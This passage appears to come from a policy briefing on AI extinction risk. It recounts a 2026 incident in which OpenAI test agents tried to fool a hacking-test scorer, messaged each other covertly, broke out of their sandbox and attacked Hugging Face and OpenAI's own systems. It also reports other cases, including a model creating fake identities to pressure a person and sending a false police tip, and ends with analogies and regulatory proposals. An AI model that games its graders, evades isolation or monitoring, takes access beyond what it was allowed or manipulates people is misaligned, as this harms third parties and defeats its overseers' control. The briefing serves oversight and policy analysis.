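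The institute warned that success in these simplified conditions does not mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, where it would have to complete every step in sequence without anybody noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all of them only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), if the chances were independent.

However, a model could try more than once. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that failures have no consequences, but a failed attempt might set off an alarm, so the quality of a developer's monitoring matters as much as the model's skill. It also assumes that each agent works alone, but OpenAI's agents did not work alone in July 2026.

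The 60% figure predates the models involved in that incident. OpenAI's agents found real companies' login credentials, took control of their machines and stored data in other people's accounts. A self-replicating model might need to do all of these things, but the agents did not have to earn money or set up a copy of a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities, and had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

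Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

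Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and by 8 July they had reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials for several of its systems, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

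In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read that a scorer would fail anyone who found the hidden code by the wrong route. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scorer did not check how the code was found. Most of the agents already had the code, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

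The agents do not seem to have been trying to escape. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. This fits poorly with a simple version of instrumental convergence in which an agent protects itself first. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group, which is close to what the theory predicts about acquiring resources. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

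### Why nobody switched the agents off

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it missed several chances to do so. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a run of the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents overloaded the software service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed some of the gaps, but the people leading the response did not realise what the messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

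Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff returned to the hacking tests after a new alert, and began stopping them about five and a half hours later. They connected the intrusion to the tests on 20 July.

OpenAI took longer to find every running version of the model. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company had made all these copies itself and kept them on computers it controlled. A legislator who asks "why not switch it off?" could reasonably also ask whether the company knows where all its copies are. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company.

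OpenAI also claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that the instructions and controls in its public products can make such attacks over a hundred times rarer. Both claims are plausible, but both rest on tests OpenAI ran itself after the event.

### Did any weights leave?

OpenAI lists credentials, code and datasets among the things the agents took, but no model weights. It mentions weights only when describing its response, in which it moved the prototype's files to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. OpenAI's use of the word "exfiltrated" could mislead a hasty reader, but it refers to Hugging Face's data and source code.

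The size of a model's files makes it less likely, but still possible, that the model could copy itself out unnoticed. The largest single download for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, which would take about six seconds at one gigabit per second. A one-terabyte model is almost 1,400 times larger. The big projects that Wijk and colleagues describe were also about cheating on the test, which stealing a model would not have helped with.

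OpenAI does not state, however, that it checked whether any model weights had left its systems. This matters because the agents later attacked OpenAI itself, gaining administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July and reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI has not said whether any of these could have given access to model weights.

The outside investigators could not settle this. OpenAI had set 13 July as the end of their study period, and they agreed to leave out the extent of the security breach. They took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they are satisfied that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their disclosing it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, and admit they cannot rule out that it misled them about what the agents did.

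Agents left the sandbox, but nobody has reported that any model weights left the company. Legislators who can demand documents could ask OpenAI directly whether any did.

### Other breaches in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into outside companies' systems without authorisation. A contractor had given the models internet access by mistake, so they had not broken out of anything.

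The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) adds several episodes that companies and researchers disclosed later. In one, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift" the model from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This is evidence about telling a running model to stop, not about switching it off. In another episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam.

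The research group Transluce also found that AI agents had tried, and apparently failed, to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. It could not confidently say whose agents they were. As the Associated Press describes them, none of these cases involved a model copying its own weights.

### The kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House. The disclosure gave them their best argument but did not prompt the bill, whose published draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure. LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a California bill with a similar requirement had passed the state legislature before the governor vetoed it two years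 earlier.

The federal bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop such a system running, cut off its users or shut it down, and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the weights, so a model that had been shut down would still need guarding.

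All these duties fall on the developer or operator, which could not use its switch on a copy running on a stranger's machines. The bill therefore mostly does not address the advocates' scenario. It does count a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, so the government could in principle step in before the model sends a copy anywhere. It would also give companies a legal reason to keep an accurate list of where their models are running, a list OpenAI apparently lacked in July.

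It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Its definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test, though an attack on another company's servers was arguably no longer part of it. The bill also defines the companies it covers by the systems they make available to others, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI never offered to the public. If the sponsors want to cover the incident they cite, they could settle both points by changing a few words of the bill.

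### Where the language went beyond the facts

When Lieu introduced the bill, he described the problem as a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The agents did get around the controls that kept them off the internet, but they did not escape the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's public products, because OpenAI had turned those off for the test. The word "rogue" also suggests that the agents had ambitions of their own, when they were trying, by bad means, to pass an exam OpenAI had set them.

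*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an unsigned article on Lieu's website, claims that OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". The models were unchecked, but "roamed" is wrong if readers take it to mean that they moved from place to place. On the public evidence, they stayed on OpenAI's computers and acted on other machines from there. Four days is, if anything, too short, since OpenAI's later report says the agents had internet access from 8 July and last attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

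The article explains that a contractor had given Anthropic's models internet access, but the headline implies that they too broke out of containment. The title of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) could similarly suggest that the models had left the companies. Lieu was more exact in a television interview in August, when he correctly said that advanced closed-weight models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*).

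Elizabeth Warren's remark after the Senate briefing, as reported by SBS, went further than any of these, describing agents that had begun to copy themselves. Nothing that OpenAI or the outside investigators have published indicates that this happened in the July incident. There were many copies of the model, but OpenAI had started them itself when it launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests. Warren's words reached the public through two news organisations and a translation, so she may have made a narrower claim.

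Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had already proposed requiring companies to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, told Reuters that the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed. But the attack happened during a test, and the main model was never going to be released, so a rule about testing before release would probably not have applied to it. Government testers might, however, run a more secure sandbox.

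Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, focused on OpenAI. He wrote to Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and asked 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. LaCasse reports that he called the test, and OpenAI's reported failure to act once it discovered the incident, "reckless". That word is debatable, since OpenAI did try to repair the damaged service before resuming its tests. But the missed alerts support his line of inquiry, and OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Hawley's letter also referred to models "going rogue", but his questions did not depend on that description being accurate.

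### How much control did OpenAI lose?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found no agreement among existing definitions of loss of control, so they proposed three degrees of it. They rank events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily, and its economic effects are too small to make it a national-level event by the US government's standard.
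- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

Stix and colleagues treat the boundaries as rough guides. They also leave out the case in which people survive but permanently lose power, because it is too uncertain to place.

Based on the public evidence, the Hugging Face incident was a deviation. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days, OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators described damage on a national scale. The deviation was serious because the agents used their unauthorised internet access for eleven days before OpenAI understood what was happening.

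The answer differs under other definitions. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so the incident falls outside their definition. The Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If the attack counts as outside testing, it clearly meets this definition. Two legislators could therefore disagree about whether the incident was a loss of control, and each could cite one of these definitions.

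Stix and colleagues worry that applying the term to lesser events is "crying wolf" and will make people more sceptical of the real threat. The opposite worry is that people will dismiss a useful warning because the harm was small. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A briefer can respect both concerns by calling the attack a contained incident that exposed serious weaknesses in a leading company's controls.

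A copy that kept itself running on stolen machines would be much harder to classify as a deviation. People would have to find and clean every computer it had reached, with no single company in charge of the search. If it also kept attacking others, as the July agents did, the damage could easily put it in the middle category. To reach the highest category, it would also have to defeat everyone trying to remove it.

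## What do comparisons between humans and animals show?

A copy of a model running on stolen machines would threaten humanity only if it could defeat everyone who tried to remove it. García Martínez's briefings leave out this fourth step of the extinction argument, and advocates who include it seldom describe how a machine would win. They often compare us with animals instead. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Machines that outclassed us as much as we outclass gorillas might make that sort of decision about us.

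### Gorillas, chickens and tigers

Stuart Russell named the *gorilla problem* in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to a review in The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The NZ Herald quotes him on gorillas: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, but his point would hold even if they were thriving, because their prospects would still depend on humans.

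Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School retold the problem for readers interested in policy in a 2024 opinion piece in the Taipei Times. He writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that humans now risk creating a machine that will outsmart them "not by accident, but by design".

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees in a 2017 reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that machines could rapidly make themselves more intelligent, according to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that criticises the comparison. In interviews in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. He also compared AI to a tiger cub that is lovely to have around, but whose owner should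 worry unless he is sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up.

The gorillas' ancestors never had a chance to prevent humans from evolving, whereas the tiger cub's owner chose to keep it and still has control over it. Hinton makes a third comparison, between a mother and her baby, which leads to a different remedy.

### What senators have heard

Russell testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he raised the same question without the gorilla comparison, asking how we "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control. He said humanity's response was like getting an email from aliens who planned to arrive in 50 years and sending back an out-of-office reply.

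Russell's most useful comparison, in a footnote, is with a person who loses at chess to a better program. He writes that "competence is the problem" with AI, as it is for the chess player, whereas films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* suggest that the danger is machines unexpectedly becoming conscious. At the hearing, a senator complained of the public's "science-fiction image" of a device out of control, and said the witnesses' own testimony had in a way reinforced the nightmares, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. The chess example would have been a good answer to the senator.

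The chess comparison has several advantages over the gorilla comparison. Anyone with a phone can check that a program can beat them, and nobody imagines that the program hates its opponent or wants to rule him. It also explains why advocates needn't say exactly how a machine would win. A club player can't predict a strong program's moves, or he would play as well as it does, but he can safely predict that he will lose. Chess shows that a machine can outplay us without malice, but the program can only move pieces, and losing does the player no harm. The gorilla comparison is still needed to show what people could lose.

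Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that human-style intelligence is "extremely powerful." He added that building something smarter than us with anything like our current understanding would lead to a loss of control.

The public accounts of Hinton's briefing in September 2026 mention no comparison between humans and animals, though nobody kept minutes. According to HuffPost Greece, he called the recent Hugging Face break-in a "small Chernobyl". John Kennedy worried afterwards about an independent species superior to humans, which sounds as if somebody had compared humans with animals, but he may have thought of it himself.

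### The comparison as an argument

Written out, the gorilla problem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because they have a large cognitive advantage over them.
2. AI systems may come to have a similar advantage over humans.
3. So AI systems may come to decide what happens to humans.

The conclusion is modest, since it is qualified with "may" and doesn't specify what the machines would decide. The argument depends mostly on its first premise, a causal claim, because the gorillas' predicament supports the conclusion only if cognitive advantage caused it. If something else did, we would have to ask whether AI systems are likely to have that too.

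### Did intelligence give humans their power?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the usual story is wrong. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and people do better on many mental tasks. But chimpanzees have better working memory and can apparently beat people at some video games, including some with complicated mazes. The differences researchers stress are humans' abilities to learn language, learn a great deal from one another and cooperate unusually well within their groups. Together, these abilities produced science and a technology that each generation improves.

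The timing supports him. If bigger brains had been enough, humans should have become dominant soon after evolving them. A commenter under the forum post notes that our species is perhaps 200,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. For most of that time, people with brains roughly like ours were much less powerful than we are. Another commenter warns against taking this too far, since even early humans relied on cooking and grinding their food, skills they had to learn from others. Still, culture takes time to accumulate, so we would expect a long delay if it explains most of human dominance.

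Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of the 21st century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's advantage to the intelligence of all the people who lived between them, and infers that a machine as clever as one person would achieve almost nothing on its own. Even a machine twice as clever as any human wouldn't have technology twice as good, though it could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses.

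Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, worked on it. She argues that if a comparable project took a hundred thousand people, we shouldn't expect one entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo them.

She allows an exception for work that depends on the best single mind. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first machine to do so surpasses the best human and the whole species at once.

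The usual reply to Vinding and Grace is that AI systems could have culture too, and more of it. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can very quickly copy a trained model with everything it has learned. Language models have already absorbed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at extracting knowledge from humanity's records and at coordinating with each other, so they may be better placed to compete with us if the cultural explanation is right than if the simple one is.

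The Hugging Face attack now provides some evidence for part of the reply. OpenAI's agents built up a shared stock of messages and files, and hundreds of them used it to do something that no single agent seems to have set out to do. This was a small, short-lived example of numbers and shared knowledge producing power. However, the agents were copies of two models, not a society of varied individuals.

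The reply keeps the conclusion but changes the first premise. If human power came from numbers and shared knowledge, the concern is a large population of cooperating machines, each perhaps no smarter than a capable person. People have more ways to limit such a population than to limit one superior mind. They can restrict how many copies run, what the copies may say to each other, and whether they keep anything from one job to the next. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart and failed, so such limits take work. Legislators can at least ask companies what their limits are, though those who have heard only the argument about gorillas and brains would not think to ask.

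### Can the leap happen twice?

Vinding's main objection is that humans crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language or physics and humans have both, which he calls a zero-to-one difference. Astronomers already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a machine could only improve on their predictions, a much smaller step than going from no astronomy to having it. Humans have also gone from harvesting no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine could harvest more, but humanity already increases its harvest every year.

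He concludes that AI could never be as baffling to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to a claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson said that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and humans are capable of it. The writer Ramez Naam imagines a solar system turned into one computer and points out that he can already calculate limits on how much computing it could do.

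In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, does not see how anyone could be confident that humans can understand everything significant. He offers quantum physics as a hint that they can't, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its invention.

Nobody can settle this by argument, but the case for extinction risk may not depend on settling it, because understanding an opponent in general terms is different from being able to beat it. Vinding's own example, chess, shows the difference. He uses it to attack a popular picture in which Einstein scores 100 for intelligence, the village idiot 90 and a chimpanzee 60, while AI might score many hundreds more. If the human range were that narrow, he says, computers should have passed through it quickly. But they took more than four decades,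 and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw a half. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 and an expert at 2,000 or a little more. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would be rated about 3,600.

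| Game | Gap in points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner against Carlsen | 2,582 | about 1 in 3 million |
| Expert against Carlsen | 882 | 0.6% |
| Carlsen against a perfect machine | 718 | 1.6% |

Vinding is right that the human range is wide, and that in chess the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But Carlsen would score only about one and a half points in every hundred games against a top chess engine. So in a winner-takes-all contest, a fairly small advantage in the relevant skill is enough for an opponent to win almost every time, even if it isn't beyond our understanding or as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

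Many contests are not decided by intelligence. Grace points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can't beat a sensible human, and the best forks are probably about 95% as good as a fork can be. Other tasks are hard because of how the world works, so even a superb forecaster might not predict the weather much further ahead than people can now. A commenter on the forum adds that animals competing for food or mates often hold back from all-out fights. He also mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who shows that he can't swerve beats a more intelligent opponent, whose best response is to swerve. But a clever machine could make the same commitment first, and such threats are a poor defence for people.

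Russell's testimony gives another reason for caution about ratings. An average player can defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player by using an unusual but legal style that would cause a human opponent no difficulty. Their ratings came from games against opponents who played normally. AI systems that seem to outclass us might have similar weaknesses, which people could exploit if they found them in time and could try more than once.

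### How often does the cleverer side win?

The gorilla comparison rests on one species, since only humans have dominated the others in this way. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for a second case and does not find one. Chimpanzees are smarter than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards kill them fairly often. Grace also gives the example that elephants do not rule gnats. Among animals in general, intelligence seems to be one useful trait among many until it passes some threshold, which we know of only because humans have passed it.

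Differences among people also give little support to the theory that greater intelligence leads to dominance. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage that falls far short of dominance. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence must eventually make up for having less of all of these. An AI system might own nothing, have no vote and receive no wages, and people might sensibly refuse to trust it with much.

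Part of Grace's 2022 argument is out of date, because companies have since connected agents to email, code and payment systems without waiting to find out whether they are trustworthy. Russell told senators in 2023 that AI systems could already buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis, and hire people to do what they couldn't do themselves. An AI system that earns no wages can still spend its owner's money. But the underlying point still holds, and it is useful to legislators because the law determines what a system may own, sign or operate, however intelligent it is.

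Grace also applies the extinction argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match what is good for everyone, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. The argument would lead us to expect them to have destroyed us by now, but they do a certain amount of damage, which governments more or less contain. An obvious response is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or stop work at the end of the day. Grace would accept that, but she says the argument should then mention it. This is a fair demand, and meeting it improves the argument. AI systems are worrying because they could have a corporation's reach without depending on human staff.

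### Gorillas did not design us

The ancestors of gorillas had no say in whether humans evolved, but people can decide whether to build a more capable machine, what to train it to do and when to stop. Campanella concludes that the future of AI is in our hands. Conitzer concedes that his own analogy with ants is "very much broken" in this respect, because humans create AI and ants did not create humans.

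Russell's own remedy depends on this difference. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. Uncertainty might do this by giving a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being what its owner wants, which earns 10 points, and a 10% chance of being a mistake, which loses 20 points. If it acts without asking, its expected score is 9 − 2 = 7 points. If it asks first, and the owner always knows the right answer, he allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so its expected score is 9. A machine that was certain the action was right would expect no gain from asking.

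The result changes if the owner gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones. The machine then expects 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 points from asking, less than it gets by going ahead. With these numbers, it stops deferring once he is wrong more than about 18% of the time. So the design works best while people can judge the machine's proposals well, and the gorilla problem is about what happens when they no longer can.

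Designing something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Developers choose the training but not the weights it produces, and Russell told senators that language models may be forming objectives that nobody has any way of finding out. There is also no single designer who could reconsider, because many companies and several governments are building these systems, and one that stops may fall behind. Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, we have a choice, though a great many people must make it together. That still puts us in a better position than the gorillas, and it is a good argument for the legislation that advocates want, so it is odd that they so often use a comparison in which the weaker party can do nothing.

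### What would the stronger party do to us?

If the argument is right and AI systems gain the power that humans have over other species, the outcome depends on the systems' goals. People have cut down gorillas' forests and hunted them for meat, but they have also created national parks for them and paid for rangers and vets. As a result, mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s. Humans could easily have wiped out gorillas but have not. There are more than 20 billion chickens because people find them useful, but it would be hard to call that a good outcome for the chickens.

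Advocates reply that the worst harm to animals is usually a side effect. Hardly anyone who clears a forest for farmland hates the gorillas living there. Similarly, an AI system with a large project might need land, electricity or raw materials that we also use, and it could harm us without any ill will.

The mixed record still weakens the comparison as an argument about extinction risk specifically. Some people care about gorillas, and their efforts are why a few hundred animals survived rather than none. The comparison gives no evidence about whether any AI system would care about humans. It fits the broader meaning of existential risk better, because a species that survives in reserves at someone else's discretion has lost control of its future, even if it is well looked after.

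Comparisons with animals may also mislead us about motives. A tiger grows up to be dangerous because evolution made it a predator, and humans spread across the planet partly because evolution gave them an appetite for food, territory and status. Nobody has bred AI systems to want these things. The standard answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same sub-goals. At a conference in August 2025, Hinton named two, staying alive and getting more control, and said he expects intelligent systems to develop them quickly, according to the Greek news site Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*. As with the shutdown tests, it is hard to know how strong these reasons would be in a real system that also has other aims.

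Russell suggests that language models could acquire human goals more directly, because developers train them to imitate what people write. People write to persuade, sell things, win office and find someone to marry, and a model that learns to imitate all this "may absorb all-too-human goals in the process". He described how an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent pages telling a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. But it is hard to tell a goal from a very good imitation of one, and a model that imitates people could just as well pick up their kindness. Campanella mentions Google's LaMDA, which told an engineer that it had a deep fear of being turned off. He thinks it was probably drawing on stories about machines that come to life.

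AI could be dangerous without evolved drives, but comparing it to a tiger cub, or people to chickens, implies that it has them. A listener who pictures a predator or a greedy farmer has assumed a motive that the advocate still has to argue for.

### What is left of the gorilla problem

The comparison is weak evidence about what AI will do. It draws on one case, whose cause scholars dispute, and applies it to AI, which differs from an ape in most respects. Adding chimpanzees, chickens and ants does not provide more cases, because humans are the dominant species each time. The gorillas' situation should make almost no difference to anyone's estimate of whether AI will kill us in the next decade.

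The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that a machine's lack of a dangerous body, or of hatred for us, is not a good reason to feel safe from it, though many people assume otherwise. Gorillas are stronger than humans, and we bear them no grudge, yet they depend on us completely. One case is enough to show that such dependence is possible. Even if human power came mainly from culture, gorillas still depend on us, and AI systems could in principle have whatever produced that dependence.

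An AI may not need to surpass us as far as we surpass gorillas to be dangerous. Conitzer describes a machine that understands the world less well than we do in some ways and can't keep itself going for a year, but has special abilities that let it suddenly design and release an organism that kills everyone. He finds this scenario more realistic than some others, and a legislator who rejects every animal comparison would still have reason to worry about it.

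A briefer who uses the gorilla comparison should explain that it illustrates how gorillas' fate depends on humans even though humans don't hate them. The comparison doesn't show that AI systems might gain a similar advantage over humans and use it badly, so the other steps of the argument have to support that claim. Only a message test can show whether the comparison persuades an audience.

### Mothers, babies and ants

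The gorilla problem gives people a reason to stay in control, either by not building a superior machine or, as Russell hopes, by building one that defers to them. Hinton doubts that they can. At the same 2025 conference, he said that making AI submissive would not work, because systems much smarter than us would find ways round the rules. They might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he found of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts.

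Geoffrey Hinton repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he urged technology companies to stop thinking of superintelligent AI as an executive assistant. He said it would have to care more about us than about itself, and that only AI systems of that kind could protect us from rogue ones. According to one of his slides, it should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

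The mother-and-baby comparison changes what the stronger party wants but leaves it stronger. A legislator who accepts the gorilla comparison has reason to support bans and shutdown switches. One who accepts the mother and baby has reason to fund research on how training shapes a system's motives, and would expect any switch to work only until the machine became capable enough to get around it. Hinton supports both approaches. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence and, according to a machine-written summary on HuffPost Greece's page, asked at the September briefing for laws requiring shutdown mechanisms. The two approaches are consistent if control is a temporary measure. But he also said in Toronto that more powerful AI was inevitable, so in the long run his plan depends on AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby.

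He argues that a machine's maternal instinct would last. A caring machine, he thinks, would mostly not want to remove the instinct, because it would not want us to die. This is instrumental convergence working in our favour, because if an agent has a reason to keep its goals unchanged, a good goal should be as hard to remove as a bad one.

Hinton has proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, but he has said that he doesn't know how to give it that goal. Mothers have evolved instincts and face social pressure to look after their children. An AI system has neither unless its developers find a substitute. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which covers the latest version of his proposal, notes that researchers have no reliable method of ensuring that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first.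 The objection that the tiger cub comparison assumes an evolved drive therefore applies to the mother comparison too.

"Controlled by her baby" also overstates the baby's power. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and she decides what is good for it. Conitzer explores what this could mean for us by imagining that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He writes a series of fictional memoirs by those humans, each of whom serves the ants in a different way.

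In the first scenario, humans build bridges for ants and spear anteaters but never study the world, so when a disease arrives they don't know how to respond. In the second, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside the colonies. In later scenarios, some humans are allowed only to give the ants information, and they find it impossible to explain a fungus to them. Others are allowed to take only actions that an ant would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die. Every limit that prevents something like the anteater farms also prevents much of the help humans could give.

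The last memoir comes closest to Hinton's proposal. Its humans try to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, though not unanimously, to send some ants away at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant.

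Unlike ants, humans could understand much of what a more capable machine told us, if Vinding is right about language and science. But even if Hinton's plan succeeded completely and nobody died, the machine could still decide what our limited potential was and how we should realise it. That outcome would fail the standard Russell put to the Senate, which was that humans keep power forever.

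## What do comparisons with nuclear weapons, medicines and bridges imply?

Advocates tend to compare AI with other technologies when they move from describing the danger to asking for laws. A legislator who accepts that humans could end up like gorillas has a reason to worry, but the comparison doesn't suggest a law. If she accepts that AI is like a new medicine, she can propose that companies test it before selling it, as governments already require for drugs.

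Governments have already tried some policy for each thing that advocates mention, and for two that their opponents prefer.

| If AI is like… | Governments already… | So for AI they might… |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Sign treaties and send inspectors | Ban or limit the most capable systems worldwide, and inspect data centres |
| Pandemics | Watch for outbreaks and keep emergency plans | Require incident reports and prepare for a shutdown |
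| Medicines and aircraft | Approve each product before sale | License each model before release |
| Bridges | Demand a proven margin of safety | Make developers prove that a system is safe |
| Electricity and the internet | Regulate particular uses as people adopt them | Leave AI in hospitals or cars to the existing regulators |
| A race with a rival | Spend heavily and remove obstacles | Avoid rules that slow developers down |

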